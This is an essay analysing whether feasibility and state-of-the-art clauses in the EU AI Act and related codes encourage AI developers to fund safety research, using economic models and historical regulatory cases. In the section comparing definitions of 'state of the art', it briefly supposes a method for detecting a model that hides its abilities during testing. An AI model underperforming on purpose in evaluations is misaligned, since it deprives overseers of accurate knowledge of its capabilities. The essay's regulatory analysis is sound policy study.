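# State-of-the-art and technical-feasibility clauses in law, and whether they make AI developers invest in safety research

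## What the clauses require and how they differ

State-of-the-art and technical-feasibility clauses tie a legal duty to what technology can do at the time. A technical-feasibility clause requires a result, such as a cleaner exhaust or a secure network, only as far as engineers know how to deliver it. A state-of-the-art clause requires companies to match the current level of technique, however advanced that is. Legislators use both in fields that change faster than they can amend the law, such as vehicle emissions, cybersecurity and medical devices. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains several. Because the duty changes with the technology, the companies that develop the technology have some influence over how much the law requires of them. This could either push AI developers to improve their safety techniques or reward them for leaving those techniques immature.

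Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers, meaning companies that put an AI system on the market under their own name, to mark the system's output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. According to the European Commission's page *Article 50*, the marking must be robust "as far as this is technically feasible". A company that sells an image generator in the EU might hide a watermark in the pixels that survives compression and cropping but vanishes when a second image model redraws the picture. Would that company have complied?

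The European Commission (2026) answered part of this in guidelines issued in July, which do not bind the courts but show how the Commission reads the law. Robustness covers "both common alterations and adversarial attacks", so the redrawn picture counts against the company. A solution is technically feasible if a provider can implement it with currently available technology, methods and engineering practices. The test is objective, so a small firm cannot use its own lack of skill or staff as an excuse. But no provider has to use a solution that is "not yet developed or available on the market".

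If no watermark anywhere survives redrawing, the company has done enough. If a competitor sells one that does, the company probably has to license or match it, although Article 50(2) also lets it weigh the cost. A half-finished prototype in the company's own laboratory is an awkward case. Nobody can buy it, and the guidelines do not count research "still in an experimental stage" as state of the art. On a natural reading, the company does not have to do more until it finishes the prototype or somebody else builds an equivalent.

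### Four kinds of rule

A *feasibility limit* is a clause that requires a result only as far as it is technically feasible, so the duty is smaller when techniques are weak. A *state-of-the-art floor* requires at least the current state of the art, so the duty rises when anyone improves the technique.

Two other kinds of rule set requirements that do not change as techniques improve. A *technology-forcing target* is a fixed result, due by a fixed date, that no available technique can yet deliver at acceptable cost. A law requiring that 99% of watermarks survive redrawing would set such a target if it took effect in 2029 and no current watermark came close to that rate. An *acceptability gate* bars a product from sale or use unless its remaining risk is acceptable, regardless of what existing techniques can achieve.

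| Kind of rule | When the technique improves | When the technique stalls | Wording in the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility limit | The duty grows towards the full result | The duty stays small and the shortfall is lawful | Art. 50(2): "as far as this is technically feasible"; Art. 9(5)(a): "in as far as technically feasible"; Art. 15(4): "as resilient as possible" |
| State-of-the-art floor | The duty rises for every company, including those that did no research | The duty stays where it is, and no company may drop below it | Arts. 8(1) and 50(2): "generally acknowledged state of the art"; Art. 15(1), read with Art. 8(1): "appropriate level"; Art. 55(1)(a): "reflecting the state of the art" |
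| Technology-forcing target | The duty stays the same and becomes cheaper to meet | The duty stays the same; companies pay, withdraw or win a delay | None in these articles |
| Acceptability gate | More products pass | Products with too much remaining risk stay off the market | Art. 9(5): residual risk "judged to be acceptable" |

Articles 8, 9 and 15 concern high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Article 55 concerns the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk.

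Real provisions combine these kinds of clause. Article 50(2) lists the "generally acknowledged state of the art" among the things to take into account, along with cost and the limitations of each type of content. These factors seem to give providers reasons to do less, but the European Commission also treats the state of the art as a requirement. Marking must align with it, and providers must "continuously adapt" as it moves. A company therefore may not do less than accepted practice, but an authority will struggle to fault it for not doing more.

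Article 9(5), as given on the European Commission's page *Article 9*, sets two requirements. The provider must reduce risk through design as far as technically feasible, and the remaining risk must be acceptable. Weak techniques can excuse a provider from reducing risk further, but they should not excuse an unacceptable remaining risk, so a provider that has done everything feasible may still have a system it cannot sell. It is unclear how strict the second requirement is, for two reasons. First, the article does not specify who judges acceptability, and in the first instance that will usually be the provider. Second, Article 9(3) limits the whole article to risks that a provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through design or through technical information. On a literal reading, the acceptability requirement therefore does not cover a risk that nobody knows how to reduce. That would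 be a strange result, and no court has had occasion to rule on it, since the high-risk duties start in December 2027 at the earliest.

A stricter requirement took effect on 2 December 2026. The amending regulation (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026) bans systems that foreseeably generate realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, unless the system has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards that reliably prevent this. Providers can argue about what is reasonable, but no clause in the provision excuses them if good safeguards do not exist yet.

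### Two levels under one name

"State of the art" means different things in different parts of this regime. For Article 50, the European Commission defines it as a developed stage of technical capability that is based on "consolidated findings of science, technology and experience" and accepted as good practice. This doesn't necessarily include the newest research. The Commission took the definition from its request that European standards bodies write standards for high-risk systems, so the same definition probably applies to Article 8(1).

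The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models (GPAI Code) sets a higher standard. Its Safety and Security chapter, written by independent experts, defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice" (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*). Best practice is what the providers of the most advanced models accept among themselves as the best way to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The Commission's "accepted as good practice" is therefore about level with the Code's best practice, or somewhat below it.

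Suppose a university group publishes a better way to detect that a model is hiding its abilities during a test. Under the Code's definition, the method can count as state of the art as soon as experts recognise it as the forefront. Under the Commission's definition, it counts only after others have tried, confirmed and adopted it. That delay could last years, and the companies under the duty influence how long, because general acceptance depends largely on what they do. The Code's definition gives them less control over what the duty requires, at least on paper. German and EU security law grade techniques in a similar way.

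The higher level also has weaknesses. Samwald and colleagues write that appropriate measures will "often" require at least the state of the art, and they allow a less advanced method where that method can conclusively rule out systemic risk. The Act itself, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, requires evaluation with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The word "standardised" favours settled methods, since work at the forefront of research has rarely had time to become standard. The Code is also voluntary, so a company that has not signed it can argue that Article 55 requires less.

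### What following a code or a standard does

Most companies will follow a document that translates these phrases into measures. For general-purpose models, this is the GPAI Code of July 2025. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among its signatories, and xAI for the safety chapter only. For marking, it is the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content of June 2026 (the Marking Code), whose measures currently include two layers of marking for most content. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have found both codes adequate.

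Samwald and colleagues state that adherence to a code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and the law firm Orrick, in *EU AI Act* (2026), says the same of the Marking Code. Signatories can, however, expect easier supervision. According to the European Commission, authorities will concentrate on whether signatories to the Marking Code have carried out its measures, and may count those efforts in a company's favour when setting a fine. Fines under Article 50 run up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company that does not sign has to show by other means that it complies. The Commission suggests that it compare its own measures with those in the code, point by point, which in practice makes the code the standard even for companies that reject it. The Commission also warns non-signatories to expect more requests for information.

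A harmonised standard is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. It takes legal effect once the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A system that conforms to the standard then has a presumption of conformity with the law, though artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40* limits this to the requirements that the standard covers. The presumption shifts the burden of proof to the authority, which has to show that the company falls short. Codes of practice do not create this presumption, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* on standards points out.

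So far the standards give little guidance on how good a safety technique must be. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first to appear, which covers quality management, or how a company organises its compliance work. That standard has had legal effect since 14 October 2026, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. The risk management standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), was still a draft in May. The catalogue entry for the cybersecurity standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, lists a publication date of January 2027.

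Once standards set technical levels, they will change companies' incentives. The level in a written standard stays fixed until a committee revises it, and in the meantime a company that follows the standard can ignore a better technique at little legal risk. Conversely, a company that gets its own technique into the standard can make it the easiest way for others to comply. Samwald and colleagues provide a similar opportunity in the GPAI Code, under which a provider that achieves equal or better safety by more efficient means has advanced the state of the art, and its method merits "consideration for wider adoption".

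### Inventing, improving and adopting

Whether a clause works depends on whether the goal is to get safety techniques invented, improved or adopted. For watermarks, invention means producing the first one that survives redrawing, improvement means raising its survival rate from, say, 40% to 90%, and adoption means building an existing one into a product. A floor can clearly increase adoption, because developers who lag behind accepted practice have to catch up. It does not necessarily increase safety research investment, which here means the money, staff and computing that go into inventing or improving safety techniques.

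Research spending is the most direct measure of that investment, but AI developers rarely publish a breakdown of their budgets, and much of the work is hard to classify. Training a model to follow instructions more faithfully makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a company can record the cost as either safety research or product development. Spending also doesn't show whether the research succeeded.

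Patents and papers are easier to count, but a count gives a trivial result the same weight as an important one, and software companies often prefer secrecy to patents. A worse problem for this question is that the count includes only what companies disclose, and a company that fears a stricter duty has a reason not to disclose. A drop in safety papers could mean that research stopped or that it continued unpublished.

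Tested performance comes closest to measuring what the law is meant to achieve. A tester can apply a fixed set of edits to a thousand marked images and count how many watermarks a detector still finds. The score depends heavily on which edits the tester picks, and a new attack can ruin the score of an unchanged watermark. A better score also does not show who paid for the improvement, which may have come from a university or from general progress in AI. The share of products that use a technique measures only adoption, so it can reach 100% even if the watermark barely works.

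Good evidence that a clause caused research would therefore combine several of these measures. For example, spending and tested performance might both rise more at companies subject to the clause than at similar companies that are not.

### Three positions

Critics argue that these clauses reward immature techniques, because a weak technique keeps the duty small and a company that proves more is possible makes its own duty stricter. Defenders reply that the duty becomes stricter whenever anyone improves the technique, including a rival or a university, so failing to improve it is risky, and a company that leads can profit from the burden on its competitors. Others think relying on the wording of these clauses is the wrong approach. They would make developers pay for harm, through charges or liability without proof of fault, and have governments fund safety research directly.

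## The case that the clauses reward immature techniques

Critics of these clauses draw on an old problem in the economics of planning. In the Soviet Union, a factory that met or exceeded its target got a higher target for later years, so its manager had a reason to produce less than the factory could (Bhaskar, 2014). Economists call this the *ratchet effect*. In regulation, it is the incentive to hold back an improvement because showing that more is possible leads to a stricter duty. Cadot and Sinclair-Desgagné (1995), in *Innovation under the Threat of Stricter Environmental Standards*, compare it to the situation of prisoners of war, who may get more work if they work hard at first and show the camp authorities how much they can do.

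### From Soviet factories to car exhausts

*The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) treated the manager's choice as a trade-off between a bigger reward now and harder targets later, but left open why the planner does not set the right target from the start. *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) explains that the planner can't, because only the factory knows how productive it is. The planner has to pay enough for an unproductive factory to cover its costs. A productive factory can earn the same pay at lower cost and keep the difference, and it keeps more when the planner thinks it is probably unproductive. It therefore gains by producing less to pass for an unproductive one.

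The problem would disappear if a planner could commit to never using what it learned. Freixas and colleagues assume that planners cannot make this commitment, because in practice they mostly don't. In a related two-period model, Tirole and Laffont (1988) found that able and less able agents often behave alike in the first period, so the principal learns little from their performance about who could do more.

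The argument is that a company knows better than the regulator what safety techniques its engineers could develop, so the regulator bases the requirement on what companies have already shown they can do. A company that shows it can do more gets a stricter requirement and has to pay to meet it every year. The company can foresee this before it starts the research, so it does less research or keeps quiet about the result.

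Yao (1988), in *Strategic responses to automobile emissions control*, applied this to cars. Puller (2006), in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, summarises the model. The regulator wants to force the industry to develop cleaner technology, but it cannot commit to a standard in advance and does not know how much the industry could invent. If cars are still dirty at the deadline, the regulator cannot easily tell whether the problem was hard or the industry did too little research. Enforcing a standard that nobody can meet at reasonable cost would hurt buyers and workers as well as car makers, so the regulator has a reason to relax it. An industry that decides on its research jointly therefore has an incentive to invest too little.

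A feasibility limit is worse in one respect than Yao's setting, where a well-informed regulator could have insisted on the stricter standard. Under a clause such as Article 50(2), the company is legally entitled to the weaker duty until someone develops the technique, even if the regulator knows that a year of research would produce it.

Some environmental laws also build the ratchet into the regulator's instructions. Britain's Environmental Protection Act of 1990 required the "best available technology not entailing excessive cost", which resembles Article 50(2)'s combination of the state of the art and cost. Heyes (1995), in *Lagged Regulation of Energy Industries*, explains that if regulators read such a rule as a comparison of costs and benefits, they have to demand a stricter level when a new technique makes it cheaper to cut pollution, because the stricter level becomes worth its cost.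 The public gets cleaner air if a company pays for the invention, but the stricter requirement lowers the company's return on it.

### Standards that governments will not enforce

A legislature could try to escape the ratchet by fixing a standard years in advance. *Enforcing Time Inconsistent Government Regulations* (Kleit 1988), written at the US Federal Trade Commission, explains why companies might not believe the standard will be enforced. In 1975 Congress set fuel economy standards for cars from 1978 onwards. In 1984 and 1985, car makers asked for relief for the coming model years, and the government granted it. By then it was too late to redesign the cars, so without relief the companies could have met the standard only by restricting which cars they sold.

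In Kleit's model, a company can make an early improvement F, through research and redesign, or a late improvement H, through last-minute changes. The early improvement costs aF² and the late one costs bH², where b is generally larger than a. If the government is certain to enforce the standard, the company makes the efficient amount of early improvement. If the government is certain to grant relief, it resets the standard at whatever the company has already achieved plus a fixed late step. Each unit of early improvement then raises the standard by one unit and saves the company nothing, so the company makes no early improvement.

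Between these extremes, the company guesses. If it expects relief with probability p, then in the last round of the game it makes this fraction of the efficient early improvement:

k = (1 − p)(a + b) / (a + (1 − p)b)

If late improvements cost twice as much as early ones (b = 2a), the company makes 75% of the efficient improvement when it expects a 50% chance of relief, 25% when it expects a 90% chance, and none when it is certain of relief. Kleit was writing about fixed standards, but under a feasibility limit a company is in effect certain of relief, because the law itself grants it.

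The game has two rounds, and in the first the company either meets the standard or misses it "by a great deal". A narrow miss would be a mistake, because the government might then enforce the standard. In Kleit's numerical examples, companies never comply if they think the chance that the government can grant relief is above about 55%. This threshold falls to between 15% and 20% if the government cares little about the future, for instance because an election is close.

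Kleit also gives the best evidence against the bleakest version of this argument. In the 1970s, American car makers complained about pollution limits and won some delay, but they still installed the control devices. Kleit explains that a company cannot be sure the president will overrule the agency in charge, and the agency has its own reasons to enforce the limits, such as satisfying the congressional committee that oversees its budget. If that is right, a fixed target works only when companies doubt they can get relief, and a clause that writes relief into the law removes that doubt.

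### Spreading old techniques and avoiding new knowledge

American pollution law of the 1970s relied heavily on "best available technology" rules, which required a plant to install whatever controls existed unless the cost would shut it down. In *Reforming Environmental Law*, first published in 1985, the law professors Ackerman and Stewart accept that such rules can spread established controls. But they argue that the rules give little incentive to develop better ones and "may actually discourage their development". Permits were free, so a plant gained nothing by cutting its emissions below the permitted amount. New plants and products faced stricter controls and long approval proceedings, while owners of existing plants could use the courts to delay or weaken their requirements.

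Ackerman and Stewart have stronger evidence on cost than on innovation. They cite fifteen studies of traditional pollution rules, most of which found that the rules cost far more than the cheapest way of reaching the same result. Those studies could not count inventions that nobody made, and Ackerman and Stewart also cite a more optimistic 1985 article on whether such rules can stimulate innovation. Their claim about innovation is therefore mainly an argument from incentives, like Yao's.

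Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, describes something close to the ratchet effect in chemical safety. Under American liability law, a person who falls ill must produce scientific research linking the illness to the product. A manufacturer that has done no research can generally avoid liability, since victims and government laboratories are unlikely to do it. A manufacturer that tests its product may supply the evidence for a lawsuit. Regulation can add to the problem, because a company that reports a risk can expect demands for more tests or restrictions on sales, while one that has not looked for risks has nothing to report. Wagner concludes that it is rational for manufacturers to "choose ignorance", and finds that no toxicity research existed for more than 80% of chemicals in commerce. Wagner (2024), in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance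 Causes Harm*, argues that many corporations have postponed or reduced their liability by controlling the research needed to establish it.

The 80% figure does not prove that companies were avoiding bad news, because a company with nothing to hide might not test either. Wagner puts the price of testing one chemical for cancer risk at $2–4 million, and competitors benefit from the results for free. Comparing regulated and unregulated products is more informative. A National Research Council study that Wagner cites found enough data for at least a partial hazard assessment of 94% of pesticides and 92% of drugs, which the law requires companies to test, but only about 10% of unregulated chemicals. Companies might have tested drugs more anyway, since people swallow them, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a duty to test mattered.

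The parallel with AI is limited because Wagner's manufacturers avoid finding out that a product does harm, while the critics' AI developer avoids finding out that a remedy exists. But a developer that avoids testing misses both kinds of information. If it never tries to remove its own watermark by redrawing the image, for example, it won't learn how often the mark fails or which change would fix it.

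### What the incentive looks like in money

An invented example shows how large the incentive could be. A company's watermark survives 60% of edits and costs €4 million a year to run. A one-time €5 million research project would raise the survival rate to 90%, but the better watermark would cost €10 million a year to run. No other available watermark survives more than 60% of edits.

Under a feasibility limit, the company complies today for €4 million a year. If it spends €5 million on the research, 90% becomes feasible, and the company must then deliver it for an extra €6 million a year and gets nothing in return. Under a fixed 90% target with a penalty of €20 million a year, the company pays €24 million a year without the research and €10 million with it. The research saves €14 million a year and pays for itself in under five months.

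| Rule | Five-year cost without the research | Five-year cost with the research | Effect of the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility limit | €20 million | €55 million | Costs the company €35 million |
| Fixed 90% target, always enforced | €120 million | €55 million | Saves the company €65 million |

The second row assumes that the authority collects the penalty every year. Over five years, the research and the better watermark cost €7 million a year more than the old watermark. With a €20 million penalty, the company therefore does the research only if it thinks the chance of enforcement is above 35%. If it expects the authority to give in, as Kleit's car makers did, the fixed target works no better than the feasibility limit.

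The example also concerns research that makes marking better but more expensive. Research that made the existing 60% watermark cheaper would save the company money under either rule. If it cut the running cost from €4 million to €2 million, the company would keep the difference, at least until an authority decided that the savings made a higher level affordable. A feasibility limit therefore still leaves a reason to do some watermark research, but it favours research that makes compliance cheaper over research that makes the marks harder to remove.

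### What the result depends on

In the example, one company decides what is feasible for everyone, but that may no longer hold if it has a competitor. If a rival brings out a 90% watermark, the company has to match it anyway, perhaps while paying the rival for a licence. Puller argues that a company may improve a technique precisely to raise its rivals' costs. But Kleit found that having many firms makes a standard easier to enforce only if their costs differ. Identical firms face much the same choice as a monopolist and tend to make the same one. Companies could also reach a joint decision through a trade association or a standards committee, without any secret agreement to hold research back.

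An inventor outside the industry also changes the result. In Heyes's model, an engineering firm tries to develop the technique to sell it to the polluter. The more the outsider spends on research, the more the polluter spends, because it fears having to buy the technique at a high price. In the watermark example, suppose a licence for an outsider's 90% watermark would cost €8 million a year on top of the running cost, and the company could not catch up once the outsider had succeeded. Over five years, the company is better off doing its own research if it thinks the outsider is more likely than not to succeed. A university that publishes its method for free is less of a threat, because although the duty would become stricter, the company would save the €5 million by waiting.

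Customers could also pay for the improvement. If news agencies or advertisers paid an extra €7 million a year for images with a durable mark, the company would break even over five years under any of the rules, but they probably would not pay that much. People who want to pass off generated images as photographs prefer marks that are easy to remove, and most of the benefit of a durable mark goes to people who see the image without paying the company. Customers have a more direct interest in systems that resist attack, so the critics' argument is probably weaker for those systems.

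The last assumption is that the regulator relies on the company's own account of what it can do. Ackerman and Stewart report that American environmental agencies depended on polluters for most of their data on discharges, and that when government auditors checked 921 major air polluters officially in compliance, they found 200 in violation. Heyes notes that a firm could also have an incentive to claim that successful research had failed. Independent testing would make misreporting harder, but it would not make the research worthwhile. Even a perfectly informed authority could not require the 90% watermark in the example before somebody had developed it.

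The argument so far concerns incentives, and it would take evidence to show that companies have actually withheld techniques. The best-known allegations come from the car industry.

### The objection that feasibility is objective

Defenders can reply that feasibility under the law does not depend on what a company has chosen to develop. The Commission's test is objective, so a company cannot reduce its duty by closing its watermarking laboratory if its competitors keep theirs open.

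An authority or court can apply this test most easily when a better technique is already on the market. It can run the same edits on images from both products and ask why the company did not use the better watermark. The duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). The law firm Covington explains that the Commission's guidance ties feasibility to the specific technical architecture and operating environment, so the company could still defend itself by arguing that the rival's watermark does not work with its model. The authority would then need its own engineers or an independent expert to check the claim.

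The clauses are harder to apply to a finished technique that a company keeps secret. The European Commission's exception for solutions not yet developed or on the market leaves this case unclear, since a secret technique is developed but not on the market. A court could reasonably hold that a company can implement a technique it already has. But the authority would first have to learn that the technique exists, probably from internal test results or a former employee.

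The objective test covers only what a provider could implement now, so it does not help if nobody has done the research. An authority cannot fault a company for lacking a technique that it could have had by spending €5 million two years earlier. A court could go further only by finding a duty to do research, which the Commission's reading does not support. The objection therefore holds for a company that lags behind others, but not for an industry in which no company makes progress, or for a leading developer whose own research largely determines what exists. The law firm Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* reports that the Marking Code already leaves forensic detection optional because the technique is not yet mature enough. Forensic detection looks for signs of AI generation in content stripped of its marks. Leaving it optional may simply reflect a hard technical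 problem, but the developers best placed to solve that problem would take on a new duty by doing so.

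## The case that the clauses advance safety techniques

In the critics' example, a watermark company loses €35 million over five years by doing the research, but only if nobody else does it. Defenders of these clauses think a competitor, a university or a specialist supplier usually will, so no single company can keep the legal duty low for long by shelving its own research.

### Suppliers who gain from a stricter duty

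A specialist supplier isn't bound by the legal duty and earns money when the duty becomes stricter, because every company that falls short is a possible customer. Suppose a start-up spends €5 million developing a watermark that survives 90% of edits, and ten companies license it for €1 million a year each. The start-up recovers its research costs in six months. Without the duty, it might sell very few licences.

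Outsiders can develop a watermark without much help from the companies that will use it, but to test whether a model has dangerous abilities, they need access that its developer controls. The GPAI Code, by Samwald and colleagues, addresses part of this problem. Signatories must give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models on the market, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed. They also can't normally delay publication of an evaluator's findings by more than 30 business days.

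Evaluators with this access can invent better tests as well as run existing ones, but they still need someone to pay them. Few companies build models with systemic risk, so a supplier of evaluation methods has few possible customers, and each can bargain hard or wait for the others to buy first. The supplier argument is therefore stronger for watermarks than for model evaluation.

### What the GPAI Code's drafters intended

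In recital (f) of the Code's safety chapter, Samwald and colleagues write that the chapter should encourage providers to "advance the state of the art in AI safety and security". This includes methods that reduce the risk of biological weapons without unduly reducing useful biomedical abilities, which they accept take more technical effort than blunter methods. Recital (a) often requires at least the state of the art, so they seem to intend that some companies advance the frontier and the others have to follow.

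Some of the Code's measures support this. Signatories commit to keeping their safety framework, which describes how they manage systemic risks, "at least state-of-the-art" and to reviewing it at least once a year. If evaluation methods improve enough to undermine a company's case that a model's risks are acceptable, the company has to update its report on that model. If a university group publishes a better test, every signatory could therefore have to update its reports. But these measures only require companies to keep up with the state of the art, which they can do without funding research to advance it.

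### Puller's model

Puller offers a more precise argument for why companies might do the research themselves. The model has four stages:

1. The regulator announces a future standard, which may be too expensive to be worthwhile with current technology.
2. Each company decides how much research to do to make compliance cheaper.
3. The regulator looks at the results and resets the standard at the level that is now best for society.
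4. The companies compete to sell their products, with costs that depend on the final standard and on their research.

The regulator cannot commit to the standard it announces first, so the companies know that their research will affect the final standard. A state-of-the-art clause puts authorities in a similar position, because the legal duty has to change as the available techniques do. The ratchet effect still appears in Puller's model, even though its regulator, unlike Yao's, knows everything the companies know.

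Puller adds a second effect, *raising rivals' costs*, in which a company has an incentive to improve a technique so that the duty tightens and burdens its competitors more than itself. More research also makes the company's own compliance cheaper. But the research costs money, rivals may copy the technique, and the stricter standard raises the company's own costs too. If the standard could not change, neither the ratchet effect nor the effect on rivals' costs would exist. A changeable standard therefore increases research if the company gains more from its rivals' higher costs than it loses from its own.

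Puller solved the model numerically for an invented market. A monopolist facing a regulator that could not commit did no research, and society got 83% of the possible benefit from regulation. With a committed regulator, the monopolist did some research and society got 98%. When two companies competed, commitment made little difference: their research was 0.10 on Puller's scale with commitment and 0.08 without, and society got at least 99% of the benefit either way. Neither company could safely hold back, because its rival could then innovate and raise the costs of the company that hadn't.

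### A worked example

In Puller's simulations, each company chooses how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. Economists call this Cournot competition. If the price equals a minus b times total output, and the companies' costs per unit are c1 and c2, company 1 earns:

profit = (a − 2c1 + c2)² / 9b

Let a = 100 and b = 1, and suppose both companies have a cost of 10 under the current duty. Company 1 then develops a better technique and the duty tightens. Company 1 can meet the new duty at a cost of 12, while company 2 has to use an older method that raises its cost to 20.

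| Situation | Cost of company 1 | Cost of company 2 | Price | Profit of company 1 | Profit of company 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither innovates | 10 | 10 | 40 | 900 | 900 |
| Company 1 innovates and the duty tightens | 12 | 20 | 44 | 1,024 | 576 |
| Company 2 copies the technique for free | 12 | 12 | 41.3 | 860 | 860 |

These profits leave out the cost of research. Company 1's costs have gone up, but it earns 124 more because company 2 cuts its output from 30 units to 24 and the price rises. Customers pay for part of this gain.

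The research therefore pays only if it costs less than 124 and company 2 cannot copy the result cheaply. If company 2 copies it for free, company 1 is worse off than if it had done nothing, even if the research cost nothing. By the formula, a stricter duty benefits company 1 only if it raises company 2's cost by more than twice as much as company 1's. Here, company 2's cost would have to exceed 14.

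Company 2 also has a reason to do research. If it expects company 1 to succeed, developing its own version raises its profit from 576 to 860, so it would spend up to 284. If research costs less than 124, each company does it regardless of what the other does, and both end up earning less than the original 900. Having both companies do research is good for safety, but the lower profits give them a reason to agree not to. If research costs between 124 and 284, each company does it only if it expects the other to.

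Puller argues that joint research projects need not become a way to hold back if members can also do their own research. For example, American car makers and oil refiners set up a joint project on cleaner gasoline in 1989, while one member, the oil company Unocal, continued its own research.

### Sharing a technique weakens the incentive

In the simulation with two companies, research fell from 0.08 to 0.04 when 40% of each company's technology leaked to the other, and to zero when 80% did. This is a problem for safety techniques, because the public benefits most when every company uses them. In recital (e), Samwald and colleagues note the advantages of sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure. A developer that shares a better test helps others find dangerous abilities in their models, but gives up the lead that might have made the work worthwhile.

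Keeping the test secret doesn't solve the developer's problem, because experts can hardly recognise a method as state of the art if they have never seen it. To profit from a stricter duty, the developer has to reveal enough about the test to get the duty tightened, but not so much that its rivals can comply cheaply.

Unocal managed this with patents. It applied for the first in December 1990. Six months later, it showed California's air regulator that certain changes to gasoline could cut emissions relatively cheaply, but did not mention the application. The regulator adopted standards that overlapped with the patent, and courts later ruled that Unocal could collect 5.75 cents a gallon from refiners that infringed it. Patents may be less useful to AI developers, because a company often cannot tell how a rival tests or trains its models and so cannot prove infringement.

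### When a regulator that cannot commit gets more research

Puller also found that a company can do more research when the regulator cannot commit to a standard. In this simulation, company 1 had a compliance cost parameter of 0.25, and Puller varied company 2's from 0.25 to 0.90. When company 2's parameter was between 0.55 and 0.75, company 1 did more research if the regulator could not commit, because its research could make the standard stricter for a rival with much higher costs.

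This result depends heavily on how far company 2 is behind company 1. If company 2 was only slightly behind, company 1 had almost no reason to do extra research, because the regulator relaxed the standard to keep the market competitive. If company 2 was very far behind, the regulator did not regulate at all. Between 0.6 and 0.8, the standard drove company 2 out of the market, so flexibility also produced a monopoly in most of the range where it produced more research. The game has only one round, but Puller's results for a monopolist suggest that the survivor would have little reason to do research in a second round.

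Puller warns that the results are sensitive to the assumptions and does not generalise them. The AI Act may also work differently, because a state-of-the-art floor gives an authority less room than the regulator in Puller's model to relax the duty for a struggling competitor. This could strengthen the leader's incentive when rivals are slightly behind.

Rivalry can encourage research even if the standard never changes. Montero (2002), in *Permits, Standards, and Technology Innovation*, compared fixed pollution standards with tradeable permits in a market with two companies. Under a standard, a company that finds a cheaper way to comply can take sales from its rival. Under permits, its research also lowers the permit price, which cuts the rival's costs. Standards can therefore give a stronger incentive to do research, though not under perfect competition. Montero also notes that permits compare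 more favourably if companies compete on price instead of quantity. AI developers usually sell access at posted prices, so their market may be closer to price competition.

### Whirlpool's refrigerators

Puller's first example is Whirlpool, which invested heavily in efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for stricter US energy standards. Puller quotes an executive at its competitor Maytag, who said Whirlpool believed that regulations "can be used to their competitive advantage".

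Whirlpool had another reason to do the research besides the prospect of a stricter standard. The Los Angeles Times' *A Cool $30 Million* reported in 1993 that the company had won a $30 million prize, funded by electricity companies, for an efficient refrigerator. Feist, Farhang and colleagues explain in *Super Efficient Refrigerators* that the sponsors wanted a model that beat the 1993 federal standard by at least 25% to 50%. According to BuildingGreen's *Whirlpool Discontinues "Energy-Wise" Refrigerators*, Whirlpool later stopped selling a nearly identical model nationwide because too few people bought it, probably due to its $1,500 price.

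A binding standard would have helped with this problem. *Wasting Energy on Appliances*, a Competitive Enterprise Institute article opposing the standard, quotes a Whirlpool press release that praised the standard because consumers had been reluctant to pay more for environmentally friendly products. Other manufacturers also supported stricter rules. Nadel and Goldstein report in *Appliance and Equipment Efficiency Standards* that manufacturers and efficiency advocates jointly proposed a new refrigerator standard in 1994, to start in 1998. The final rule came out in April 1997 but did not take effect until July 2001, according to *Department of Energy*, a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

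Whirlpool also tried to stop competitors from getting relief. The DOE Office of Hearings and Appeals' *Decision and Order* (2001) records Whirlpool's appeal against an exception for one manufacturer. In a related case, *Sub-Zero Freezer Co., DE Appliances, Whirlpool Corp*, it joined two other companies in opposing a 12-month extension for Viking. This fits Puller's account, although a company that has paid to comply may object to exceptions simply because they are unfair. The evidence shows that Whirlpool wanted its rivals to face the standard, but not that it did the research to make the standard stricter.

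Nadel and Goldstein write that the air conditioner maker Carrier found efficient models hard to sell in places without standards, and later supported a strict Californian proposal that most of its industry opposed. An AI developer with a durable watermark that customers won't pay extra for is in a similar position.

### DuPont's substitutes for CFCs

Puller's second example is DuPont, the largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-depleting chemicals used in refrigerators and aerosols. DuPont supported the 1987 Montreal Protocol, the treaty that limited CFCs, and spent more than $400 million on substitutes. Puller cites analysts who claim that DuPont hoped to hurt smaller producers that had no substitutes of their own.

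DuPont's commercial motive is well documented. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) found that CFCs had become barely profitable and that DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, with fewer competitors. But its research followed the threat of regulation. DuPont stopped funding work on substitutes in the early 1980s, when that threat receded, and had made only limited progress by the time it publicly supported international limits in 1986.

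*Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) confirms this order of events across the industry. It compares patents mentioning 14 possible substitutes with patents mentioning industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. The number of patents on the substitutes was flat before 1987 and rose by about 400% because of the treaty, or by about 135% according to a second method. The rise was gradual, without the sudden jump that would suggest companies had been hiding a breakthrough.

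The treaty imposed trade restrictions and fixed cuts with deadlines, so it is better evidence for fixed targets than for state-of-the-art clauses. But it counts against a simple version of the ratchet argument. Governments replaced the original 50% cut with a complete ban in the early 1990s, and Dugoua argues that new technology made this easier to agree on. Companies kept patenting substitutes even though their progress helped make the rules stricter.

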